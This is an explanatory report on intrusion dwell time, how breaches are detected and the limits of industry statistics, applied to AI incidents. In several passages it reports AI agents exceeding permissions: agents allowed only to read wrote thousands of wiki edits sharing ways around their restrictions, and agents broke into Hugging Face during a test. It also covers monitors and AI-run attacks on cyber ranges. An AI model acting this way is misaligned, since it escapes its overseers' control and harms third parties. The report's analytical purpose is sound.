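# Detection delay and intrusion dwell time in fast AI incidents

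## What dwell time is and why it may matter for AI emergencies

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access to a computer network and the detection of the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. This delay matters for how governments prepare for AI emergencies because a hotline between them cannot help until somebody knows there is something to report.

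The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up such a hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's description of it as "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. As of mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

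If an American company's model does something dangerous, somebody at the company has to notice, work out what is going on and tell Washington before Washington can use its line to warn Beijing. The argument from dwell time is that most of the delay may come before anyone notices the problem, and that a faster line between the capitals shortens only the last step.

This claim is about quantities, and it could turn out to be false. A company might spot trouble within minutes and then spend a week deciding whom to call. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a paper on how states should prepare for AI-driven crises, instead emphasizes coordination, which it calls "the first thing to fix." It recommends naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and checking which contacts already exist with AI laboratories, vendors and allied regulators. It cites the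 2007-08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, in all of which responders built their networks during the emergency. But it argues for starting with coordination largely because these steps cost little and governments can take them before a crisis, so late discovery could still waste more time than poor coordination. Good contacts may also speed up discovery, since a victim who knows whom to call can warn a company that has noticed nothing.

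### Intrusion, detection and breakout

An intrusion is a break-in to a computer system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts failed attempts as intrusions, but dwell time applies only to successful ones because it measures time after the intruder gets in. The intruder may log in with a stolen password or exploit a flaw in internet-facing software. Often the first machine holds little of value, and the intruder uses it as a base for finding others.

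Computers keep records of their own activity, such as logins, network connections and commands, which security staff call telemetry. Nearly all of the recorded activity is innocent. NIST's guide *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses "event" for any observable occurrence on a system, down to a single login attempt, and "adverse event" for one with a negative consequence. It often takes further analysis to decide whether adverse events amount to an incident, which is roughly an occurrence that endangers a system or its data without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or the rules for the system's use. The organised response begins when someone declares an incident, by which time the incident already exists.

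"Detection" can therefore refer to more than one moment. A program may flag an odd login on Monday, and a person may understand what it means on Thursday. Someone who says the company "detected" the intrusion could mean either day.

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026), another security firm, put the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case it saw at 27 seconds. Breakout time and dwell time both start when the intruder gets in, but dwell time ends only when the defender finds something. A short breakout time gives the defender little time to keep the damage to one machine, and during a long dwell time the defender doesn't know there is an intrusion to contain. Comparing 29 minutes with 14 days gives only a sense of scale, not a measure of the intruder's lead, because the first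 figure is an average over criminal cases and the second is a median over a different firm's whole caseload, which includes espionage.

### From the first trace to containment

Detection delay is a broader term than dwell time. It is the time from the start of any incident, whether or not it involves a break-in, until someone who can act on it knows about it. This includes any time an alert goes unread or misunderstood.

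An incident begins when an intruder gets in, or when an AI system first does something it has no permission to do. It leaves a trace only if a machine is keeping records where it happens, and not every device does. Kutscher describes espionage groups that target routers and virtual-private-network devices, which typically lack the telemetry that ordinary computers produce. The next stage is an alert, an automatic notice that recorded activity matches a rule or looks abnormal. When an AI system is being watched, the alert often comes from a monitor, a program (frequently itself an AI model) that reads the system's actions or written reasoning and flags concerning behaviour.

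Staff receive many alerts, many of them false, so they have to perform triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which are urgent. Recognition comes when a responsible person understands that an incident is under way and roughly what kind it is. Attribution means establishing which system or actor caused it. Notification means telling a victim, a regulator or a foreign government. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, for instance by disabling an account or shutting down an agent.

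An imaginary case shows how the delays add up. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, is working for an AI company when it finds a password belonging to one of the company's suppliers.

| Time | What happens | Stage | Hours since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The agent logs in to the supplier's server | Beginning | 0 |
| Monday 09:00 | The server records the login | Trace | 0 |
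| Monday 15:00 | Security software flags the login as unusual | Alert | 6 |
| Wednesday 10:00 | An analyst reads the alert and sees that someone is inside | Recognition | 49 |
| Wednesday 16:00 | The supplier traces the login to the AI company | Attribution | 55 |
| Wednesday 18:00 | The supplier reaches the company's security staff | Notification | 57 |
| Wednesday 19:00 | The company shuts the agent down | Containment | 58 |

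If a direct line had eliminated the two-hour notification delay, this incident would have ended after 56 hours instead of 58. It would have ended after 16 hours if an analyst had read the alert within an hour. The bottleneck is the stage whose shortening would most change the outcome, and here it seems to be the wait between alert and recognition.

The outcome, however, depends on when the harm happens. Suppose the agent copied the supplier's customer records at noon on Monday and did nothing of consequence afterwards. Ending the incident after 16 hours would not protect any of those records, and neither would an instant alert that nobody read for 43 hours. To protect them, the supplier would need to raise the alert sooner, read it sooner, and be willing to block the account before finding out whose it was. Sometimes, then, shortening any single stage, even the longest, does not reduce the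 harm.

Real incidents also go through the stages out of order. A defender can contain an intrusion before attributing it, and often should. Defenders may also delay their response on purpose. Nelson and colleagues advise weighing a quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. Automated monitors may also never raise an alert. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

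External discovery means learning of an incident from someone outside the organisation where it began. The AI company in the table found out about its own agent this way. NIST's guide recommends that organisations have a way to receive outside reports and that they take them seriously. It gives a similar example, in which a caller says that one of the organisation's systems is attacking the caller's.

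### Where the clock starts and stops

The three days in the table can be measured in several ways. The supplier can report a delay of 6 hours if it counts to the alert, or 49 hours if it counts to recognition. The AI company knew nothing until the supplier called, so its detection delay was 57 hours. All three numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell which delay it measures.

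The start of dwell time is often harder to date than the end. Kutscher reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. By the time such an organisation finds the intruder, it has long since deleted the record of the entry. An investigator who counted from the oldest surviving trace would put a stay of more than a year at 90 days or less.

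Dwell time is also hard to define for AI incidents, because there is no settled rule for when a single incident begins and ends, a gap that Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident by the harm it leads to, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. If an agent escapes its test environment on Monday and damages somebody's files on Friday, dwell time arguably starts on Monday under the database's definition. Under the OECD's, there is no incident until Friday, so a company that noticed on Friday afternoon could claim to have found it within hours.

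### The AI emergencies in question

The argument concerns a few kinds of emergency, including one in which an agent acts outside its permitted bounds with no human attacker involved. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes an example pieced together from published investigations. OpenAI had given agents timed web-research tasks and permission only to read the internet. From May 2026, the agents used an old feature of a dormant German programming wiki to write to it, leaving about 17,000 edits that shared answers and techniques for getting around their restrictions. The wiki had received about twenty edits in the previous ten years.

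In an AI-run cyberattack, a model carries out the intrusion, whether or not a person directs it. Dwell time keeps its usual meaning here, because something has broken into a victim's network. The existing figures, though, come overwhelmingly from human intruders. Kutscher writes that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. That judgement predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That intrusion was both a cyberattack and a case of agents going out of bounds.

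The remaining kind is the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the model works as before. The law is little help in determining when such an incident starts. California's SB 53, which governs the most capable models, has a category for stolen weights, but as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the theft must result in death or bodily injury. That wording excludes a theft that has so far injured nobody, even though a warning would be most useful at that stage.

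### Incidents that announce themselves and incidents that do not

Dwell time matters more when an incident has no obvious effects. When a service stops working, its users complain within minutes, so the organisation finds out even without monitoring. One of NIST's examples of an incident, a flood of connection requests that knocks a website offline, is of this kind. But if someone quietly obtains an administrator's password at a software provider, everything keeps working, and the organisation learns of it only if somebody looks in the right place or an outsider gets in touch.

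Many serious incidents go unnoticed at first and become obvious later. Another of the guide's examples is an intruder who steals credentials on a company's business network and then uses them to shut down or destroy industrial equipment. Everyone notices the shutdown, but the company could have prevented it only earlier, while the intruder was still undetected. Nelson and colleagues note that the signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, when its impact and scope may also be much larger. An organisation that waits for obvious signs will eventually detect most large incidents, but only when they are at their worst.

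If a payment network fails, its operators know at once, but they may take days to learn that an AI agent caused the failure and not a faulty update. In an emergency like that, the concern is delay in recognition and attribution, not dwell time. Good communication with other governments might shorten that delay if one of them has seen the same failure before. The case for putting discovery ahead of diplomacy is strongest for silent incidents, such as the theft of model weights, an intruder who stays hidden, or an agent writing where it had permission only to read.

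## How long intruders stay undetected in networks

The 14-day median comes from M-Trends, a report that Mandiant has published yearly for 17 years. The figure covers only break-ins that Mandiant investigates, so it is not a reliable measure of how long a competent organisation takes to notice an intrusion. The mix of those break-ins also changes from year to year, and this may explain much of the rise and fall in the median, with little of it due to defenders getting better or worse.

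### How Mandiant arrives at the figure

Mandiant's data come from its investigations for organisations that have found signs of a break-in or heard about one from somebody else. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers "targeted attack activity" that the firm investigated between 1 January and 31 December 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work. Mandiant assigns cases to years by the date of the investigation, so an intrusion that began in spring 2024 and came to light a year later counts towards 2025. The reporting period has not always been twelve months. The median dwell time of 21 days for 2021 covers the fifteen months between October 2020 and December 2021, according to Hurley (2022).

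Measuring dwell time requires an estimate of when the intruder got in. Investigators typically start from the machine where the intrusion was noticed and work backwards through login records, network logs and the dates on suspicious files. They count from the earliest trace they find, which may be later than the actual break-in, and some intruders deliberately clear system logs and disguise changes to files. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* refers to the starting point as the "assumed initial intrusion". It can also be unclear whose arrival counts. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 9% of the 2025 cases one group broke in and passed its access to another. The hand-off was so quick, though, that choosing one group's arrival over the other's hardly affects a count in days.

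Mandiant stops counting dwell time when the organisation learns of the intrusion, even if the intruder is still in the network. The organisation may learn of it from its own staff, the police, a security firm or the intruder's ransom note. A company that discovers a break-in on the third day and then needs a month to clean up has a dwell time of three days.

Mandiant reports the median length of an intrusion, which is the middle value when all cases are sorted by length. A few very long intrusions barely change it. If nine intrusions last 10 days and a tenth lasts 700, the median is 10 days and the mean is 79. Mandiant's median for 2021 was 21 days, but more than a quarter of the intrusions behind that figure lasted three months or longer. SecurityWeek reports that 8% lasted more than a year and a half, with half of those passing 700 days, and that another 20% lasted between 90 and 300 days.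 Even if every other intrusion had ended on the day it began, the mean would have been about 68 days, more than three times the median.

### From 416 days to 14

The series begins with a median of 416 days for 2011.

| Year | Median dwell time in days |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2012 | 243 |
| 2013 | 229 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2016 | 99 |
| 2017 | 101 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
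| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The earliest and latest figures in the table come from rather different mixes of cases. Much of Mandiant's early business was state espionage, and 94% of the victims it investigated in 2011 learned of the breach from outsiders. The closest match in the latest data is the espionage category, which had a median dwell time of 122 days in 2025. Dwell time has fallen by about 70% since 2011 using that median, or by 97% using the headline figure. The 70% figure is rough because the 2011 caseload was not purely espionage, but it is probably the better guide to how much harder it has become for a patient intruder to stay undetected.

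The median dwell time rose slightly in 2017, from 99 to 101 days. Mandiant vice president Stuart McKenzie, quoted in Bisson (2018), attributed the rise to investigators uncovering a growing number of old intrusions that had been running for several hundred days. Finding such intrusions is a success but raises the median, and this applies to every later year as well. In 2017 the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 to 175 days, while the median for the Americas fell from 99 to 75.5.

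The steepest proportional drop in the median, from 56 days to 24, came in 2020, when ransomware was spreading fast. Criminals who use ransomware encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for restoring them, so they have to make themselves known, usually within days. In 2021 the median ransomware intrusion lasted four days in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and nine in the Asia-Pacific region. SecurityWeek therefore suspected that the median might be falling more because of the increase in ransomware than because of better defence. Steven Stone of Mandiant was more optimistic. He told Hurley that the firm was seeing "really robust improvement" year after year, although 21 days was still a long time for an attacker to have access.

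Mandiant's caseload allows a rough test of the two explanations. Ransomware rose from 14% of its investigations in 2019 to 25% in 2020 while median dwell time more than halved, as SecurityWeek's explanation would predict. But ransomware's share then fell to 23% in 2021 and 18% in 2022, and the median kept falling, to 21 days and then 16. Something else must have shortened the typical stay in those two years. Better detection is the obvious candidate, though criminals who steal data quickly and then demand money would have had the same effect.

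In 2023 ransomware was back at 23% of cases and the median dwell time reached its low of 10 days. Help Net Security's *Global attacker median dwell time continues to fall* (2024) gives the extra ransomware as the likely cause of the drop. It also reports that victims found the intrusion themselves in 46% of cases, up from 37% the year before, so better detection may have contributed. The regional figures show how much one firm's caseload can affect the median. In the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware made up a larger share of cases than in any other region, the median fell from 33 days to 9. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa it rose from 20 days to 22, possibly because Mandiant had done an unusual amount of work in Ukraine in 2022 and the region's figures were returning to normal.

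### How the mix of cases moves the median

Suppose a firm investigates ten intrusions in a year. Five are espionage cases that lasted 120 days each, and five are ransomware cases that lasted 5 days each. The median is 62.5 days, halfway between the fifth-shortest case (5 days) and the sixth (120 days).

The next year, the firm investigates ten cases like the previous year's, plus five more ransomware attacks that each lasted 5 days. The median of the fifteen cases is the eighth value, which is 5 days. The median has dropped by 92%, even though defenders did not find any spies sooner or do anything else better.

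One extra ransomware case would lower the median as much as five would, because with six ransomware cases and five espionage cases the sixth value is already 5. If the one extra case had been espionage, the median would have been 120. Real caseloads are much larger and include many stays of intermediate length, so the actual median doesn't jump this sharply, but it also shifts with the mix of cases.

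The median can also stay the same when defenders improve. If defenders in the second year had caught all five spies in 60 days instead of 120, the median of the fifteen cases would still have been 5 days, while the mean would have fallen from about 43 days to 23. For anyone who worries mainly about hidden intruders, a separate figure for each type of intrusion is more useful than either average across all cases.

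Ransomware fell from 23% of Mandiant's investigations in 2023 to 13% in 2025, while the median dwell time rose from 10 days to 14. We would expect a rise of about that kind from the change in mix alone, even if ransomware gangs and spies each behaved exactly as before, though the figures don't prove that this was the cause.

### Spies, false employees and BRICKSTORM

Mandiant gives separate 2025 median dwell times for spies and North Korean IT workers, and both are 122 days. The IT workers take remote jobs under false identities, so the employer gives them a laptop, a password and a reason to be on the network. Help Net Security adds that in several cases such a worker stayed for more than a year.

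Mandiant offers two explanations for the rise from 11 days to 14. Kutscher writes that it probably reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. Mandiant's executive summary attributes the change in the spread of dwell times to the number of espionage and IT-worker cases. Greater stealth would probably have lengthened the typical espionage case. An increase in the number of such cases could explain the rise even if the espionage median had not changed. Comparing the 122 days with the figure for the same category a year earlier would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

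The distribution of dwell times changed less than the three-day rise in the median suggests. Compared with 2024, slightly fewer intrusions were discovered within a week, and more took between one week and six months. SecurityWeek reports the increase in the one-to-six-month range. The median seems to have risen because more intrusions went undiscovered for weeks or months, rather than because every victim was three days slower.

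The longest stays in the 2026 edition involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return at will). The mean stay in those cases was 393 days, which is not directly comparable with the 122-day median. The intruders put BRICKSTORM on the poorly monitored network appliances that espionage groups favour. These appliances have little storage and cannot run most security software. The malware works in memory and leaves few files for an investigator to examine, and according to Kutscher it routinely survives reboots and the usual clean-up.

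An intruder can also spy from an appliance without going any further into the network. Many appliances have a built-in function for copying the traffic that passes through them, which administrators use to diagnose faults. An intruder can turn this function on to collect passwords, and then may never need to touch a workstation where security software might notice the intrusion. Help Net Security describes a group that collected passwords this way at telecommunications companies and then used them to move deeper into the companies' networks.

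### Who finds the intruder

In 2025, victims first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Median dwell time still rose that year, which can happen if some intruders stay longer even as victims detect more intrusions themselves.

Help Net Security reports that intrusions had lasted a median of about nine days when victims found them themselves, and 25 days when an outside party told them. The gap reflects both how quickly each group finds intrusions and how hard those intrusions are to find. Outsiders are left with the ones internal teams have missed, which presumably include the quietest, so the figures don't show that internal teams are nearly three times as fast.

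The external median of 25 days was also up from 11 the year before, and outsiders are unlikely to have become half as quick in one year. Ransom notes may be part of the explanation. SecurityWeek points out that Mandiant classed extortion notes as external notification in the 2021 data. The median for externally reported intrusions fell that year from 73 days to 28, and some of the fall may have come from gangs that announced themselves after four days. The median for intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 12 days to 18. If the 2024 and 2025 external figures still include ransom notes, a decline in ransomware would raise the external median even if police and security firms notified victims as quickly as before.

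When attackers reveal an intrusion with a ransom note, they choose when the dwell time ends. In 2025, victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of ransomware cases, detected it themselves in 41%, and heard about it from someone else in 15%. If the attackers were first to tell the victim, a dwell time of five days means that they needed five days to prepare. If they learned to prepare in three days, dwell time would fall by two days, but defenders would be worse off because they would have less time to detect the intrusion.

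This problem would remain even if ransomware cases were left out. Ransomware made up 13% of investigations, and attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of those, or about 6% of all cases. Attackers told the victim in 14% of all cases, so more than half of these notifications came from cases without ransomware. Many were probably threats to publish stolen data. In September 2025, for example, a group sent emails claiming to have taken documents from customers of Oracle's business software. Mandiant found evidence that intruders had been exploiting the software since at least August. Victims that had noticed nothing before then learned of the intrusion from the emails.

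### The figures from Sophos, IBM and Verizon

Other companies publish times that seem comparable to Mandiant's. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the yearly report of the British security firm Sophos, is the closest in method. Its median dwell time is three days, according to ThisDay's *Sophos Report* (2026). Both companies report median dwell time, but the cases differ. Sophos combines emergency investigations with cases from its managed detection service, whose staff watch clients' networks around the clock.

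The 2025 edition of the Sophos report separated victims who called Sophos in for an emergency from those Sophos was already monitoring. In cases without ransomware, intruders stayed a median of 11.5 days in the first group and one day in the second. For ransomware the gap was small, four days against three. Monitoring does not explain all of the larger gap, because a monitoring service also records minor intrusions that it stops within hours, few of which would ever have become emergency investigations. Still, the gap is some of the better evidence that having people read alerts shortens the stay of intruders who do not announce themselves. ThisDay reports that Sophos attributes the latest decline in dwell time to faster reactions by defenders and to the movements of the attackers.

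IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a far higher average of 241 days, based on interviews with staff at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. That figure includes 60 days spent containing the breach after discovery. The remaining 181 days, the average time to identify a breach, is still thirteen times Mandiant's median. A large part of this gap must come from IBM's use of a mean. In Mandiant's own cases for 2021, the mean was at least three times the median, and the true multiple was certainly higher, because that calculation counted nearly three quarters of the intrusions as lasting zero days. IBM also relies on what organisations report about themselves, and all of its cases involved a loss of data.

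The *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the telecommunications company, covers more than 12,000 confirmed breaches, with cases from many contributors. Its prominent medians measure how long organisations took to close possible ways into their networks, whether or not anybody had used them. The median was 32 days for fixing flaws in devices at the edge of the network, and 94 days for dealing with passwords and keys that had leaked onto the code-sharing site GitHub.

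| Publisher | Figure | What it measures | Statistic | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | 14 days | First access to detection | Median | Break-ins the firm investigated in 2025 |
| Sophos | 3 days | First access to detection | Median | Emergency investigations and monitored clients |
| IBM | 181 days | Start of a breach to its identification | Mean | 600 organisations that had a breach |
| IBM | 241 days | Start of a breach to its containment | Mean | The same 600 |
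| Verizon | 32 days | Time to fix flaws in edge devices | Median | Organisations with such flaws |

Accurately quoted figures can support the claim that discovery is slow (241 days) or that it is fast (3 days). Only the Mandiant and Sophos figures measure dwell time in the sense used here. The difference between their 14 and 3 days probably reflects whose networks they examined more than any disagreement about how intruders behave.

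### Missing cases and missing records

All these figures leave out undiscovered intrusions. Suppose intruders break into twenty networks in one year, and ten of the victims notice after 10 days while the other ten notice nothing. The median for that year will be 10 days. The other ten intrusions will be counted only if someone discovers them. If that happens 500 days after the break-in, they will raise the median for a later year, by which time the intruders may have changed their habits.

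Nobody knows how many such intrusions there are, but Mandiant's investigators sometimes find one by accident. Scott Runnells, a technical director at the firm, told SecurityWeek that clients often call about a noisy intruder who is using their machines to mine cryptocurrency, and investigators then find a second, stealthier one. A quarter of the networks in the 2021 data contained more than one group. Some of the stealthier intruders would presumably have stayed undetected if a noisier one had not broken into the same network.

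Attacks that use AI agents already include such cases. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes four attackers whom CrowdStrike traced between May and August 2026, all using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One of them compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. CrowdStrike could see the agents at work because each attacker had left the attack software in an open directory on the internet. The sample therefore excludes attackers who closed their directories, and they are likely to be more careful in other respects too.

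The clients of an incident-response firm are not typical victims either. They know that they have a problem, consider it serious and can pay for help. Intrusions that an IT department ends within an hour seldom lead to a call to Mandiant, so leaving them out makes the published dwell times longer than those of break-ins in general. The data also omit small organisations that lack the staff to notice an intrusion, which has the opposite effect. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025), whose hosts work for Mandiant's parent company, asked in an episode on M-Trends whether learning security from such cases is like learning to build safely from fires, and suggested that a falling dwell time is not automatically a win for the defender. M-Trends still has an advantage over surveys because professional investigators examined the machines.

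Short log retention matters most when intruders stay a long time. Runnells explained that as dwell time increases, gaps appear in the data and some of the more critical records are lost. The problem may be growing. BriefGlance's *Identity Attacks Surge as Ransomware Groups Proliferate*, a summary of the 2026 Sophos findings, reports that cases of logs missing because of retention limits doubled in a year.

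Short log retention affects the published medians unevenly. If 90-day logs make a 400-day stay look like one of 90 days, the global median of 14 days does not change, because both numbers are well above it. The espionage median of 122 days is more likely to change, because the same error moves a stay from above the median to below it. Half of the espionage cases were recorded at 122 days or more, so investigators must often have found older evidence elsewhere. Where they missed it, the recorded stay is too short, so the true espionage median is probably higher than 122 days.

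### What carries over to AI incidents

An AI agent that exceeds its permissions resembles a spy more than a ransomware gang, because it has no reason to send a ransom note and the service it belongs to usually keeps working. It may resemble a North Korean IT worker even more, because its operator has given it an account and a task, its actions are mostly legitimate, and it may need no malware. If one figure from M-Trends has to represent such a case, 122 days is a better choice than 14, because many of the shorter stays behind the 14-day figure ended when criminals demanded money.

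AI developers, however, have an important advantage over hacked companies when they investigate an incident. When an AI company runs the model on its own computers, every instruction the agent receives and every command it issues passes through those computers, and the company can keep a copy. With these logs, it can find the first forbidden action and date it, perhaps to the minute. It can also search old records for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. Hacked companies often have no records left to search. The victims of BRICKSTORM, for example, had appliances that recorded almost nothing and logs that went back only three months.

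This advantage has limits. A developer has no such records when other people run its model themselves from downloaded or stolen weights. Privacy promises to customers may require it to delete logs early. Its records also cover only the agent's side of events, so they may show a command sent to a stranger's server but not what the server did next or whether its owner had agreed to the command. And a developer may not read the logs it has. OpenAI, for example, could in principle have looked at what its agents were sending to the German wiki.

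The 122 days should not serve as a forecast for an agent on a developer's own machines. The figure comes from networks where records were poor and often nobody was looking, and a developer need not have either problem. The Sophos comparison between monitored and unmonitored clients may be a closer guide to what is possible there. Detection took about a day when somebody was watching, and more than a week when nobody was watching until the emergency call. However, those intruders worked mostly at human speed, and an agent can do a great deal in a day.

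Future statistics on AI incidents will probably have the same faults as M-Trends, and some of their own. Too few cases are known for a meaningful median, and one more could shift it as much as in the example with the spies. A developer that begins to search its old logs will find incidents that had gone unnoticed for months, so its average detection delay will get worse just as its monitoring improves, as happened to Mandiant's figures in 2017. Mandiant's investigators date break-ins at other companies, but an AI developer that holds the only complete logs will be dating its own failures, with some freedom to decide which action counts as the first.

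## How much harm is done before discovery

Two intrusions with the same dwell time can cause very different amounts of harm. How much harm earlier discovery would prevent depends on how fast the intruder works and on whether the harm builds up gradually or comes all at once.

### Breakout in 29 minutes

In 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to a second. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies that the average time fell by roughly 40%, from about 48 minutes.

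The 29-minute average breakout time leaves out intruders whom defenders removed before they reached another system. Those intruders were presumably slower than the ones who got through, so leaving them out makes intruders look faster than they are. But a few slow cases can raise a mean, so the typical successful breakout may take less than 29 minutes.

Some intruders don't need a second machine, because many companies now keep their documents in online services that an employee opens with a single login. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes SNARKY SPIDER, a criminal group that phones employees and directs them to a fake login page. In one case the group began stealing data under five minutes after taking over an account. That intrusion had no breakout time, but the harm began well before the average intruder would have reached a second machine.

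### A 22-second hand-off and attacks that precede the patch

Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the ransomware attack or the theft. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That makes the hand-off over 1,300 times faster, but the attack as a whole has not sped up by as much. The first group, which typically gets in through a malicious advertisement or by tricking a user into running a command, now often installs the second group's malware during the same infection. It may instead set up a tunnel, a hidden connection that the second group can use to enter later. The 22 seconds is roughly how long an automatic installation takes. The second group may not use its access until much later, and it still has to find its way around the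 network.

Defenders have lost a period of warning. In 2022, staff who removed minor malware within a few hours had a good chance of doing so before a more dangerous group took over. Now the same malware may mean that a ransomware gang already has a way in, so Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent. Of the ransomware operations that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 30% began with an earlier compromise, up from 15% the year before.

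Kutscher also reports a figure for the period before an intrusion, the mean "time to exploit". This is the time from the release of a patch for a software security flaw to the first known attack using that flaw. The estimated mean is now minus 7 days, so on average the attack comes a week before the patch. The mean alone doesn't establish Kutscher's inference that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, though the inference may be true. For example, the mean would also be minus 7 days if attackers exploited nine flaws 5 days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it.

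Even when a patch comes first, defenders have little time to install it. CrowdStrike reported that when demonstration code for a flaw was public, 88% of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 happened within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups linked to China began exploiting a flaw called React2Shell within a day of researchers disclosing it in December 2025. Patching cannot keep out an intruder who arrives before the patch, so the defender then has to notice the intruder inside the network to limit the harm.

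### AI agents in a network nobody is watching

These figures mostly describe people using automated tools. The best evidence on what AI agents can do on their own comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks built for testing. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. The institute reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

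By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

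| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For comparison, OpenAI's agents spread inside Hugging Face over about 13 hours in July.

A median of 15.4 hours is far shorter than Mandiant's 14-day median dwell time, and shorter than the one-day median for the non-ransomware intrusions that Sophos handled in networks it was already monitoring. An agent working at this pace in an ordinary company would usually finish before anyone noticed it, if it was no easier to notice than a human intruder.

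The test gives no information about that condition. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders or responding to them. In an earlier account of its ranges, the AI Security Institute also said that, unlike well-defended networks, they had no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent that tries one approach after another for 15 hours could be very easy to notice, and a competent analyst might have stopped it in the first hour.

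The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. A setup error gave the models no passwords but more access to internal systems than intended, so the 15.4 hours leaves out some of the work of breaking in. The test network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9 notes that the institute still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

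Another evaluator, Irregular, also found rapid but limited progress in tests of attacks on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, called Elite.

Outside the laboratory, AI seems so far to be speeding up familiar attacks more than enabling new ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency says that AI makes attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploit are not new. A company that fixes those weaknesses can still keep many of these attackers out.

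### Harm that grows until containment

Suppose an intruder copies 1,000 customer records a day. It will have 10,000 records if somebody stops it after 10 days and half as many if somebody stops it after 5, because the harm is the daily rate multiplied by the delay.

Now suppose that malware starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every day. After *t* days it has infected 2^*t* machines, or 32 after 5 days and 1,024 after 10. Stopping it after 5 days instead of 10 therefore prevents 97% of the infections.

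Malware that spreads by stealing credentials can grow exponentially, because each new victim's credentials let it reach others. CrowdStrike describes malware that stole software developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages, with no one directing it. The group behind it compromised more than 300 packages in one day in May 2026. If such an outbreak began with one package and grew exponentially to 300 in 24 hours, the number would double about every three hours. Stopping it three hours sooner would then roughly halve the number of packages compromised.

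Suppose the delay in the 10-day examples consists of 8 days before discovery, 1 day to notify people and decide what to do, and 1 day to carry out the response.

| Change | Days until containment | Records stolen at 1,000 a day | Machines infected, doubling daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| Halve the time before discovery | 6 | 6,000 | 64 |
| Halve notification and decision | 9.5 | 9,500 | 724 |
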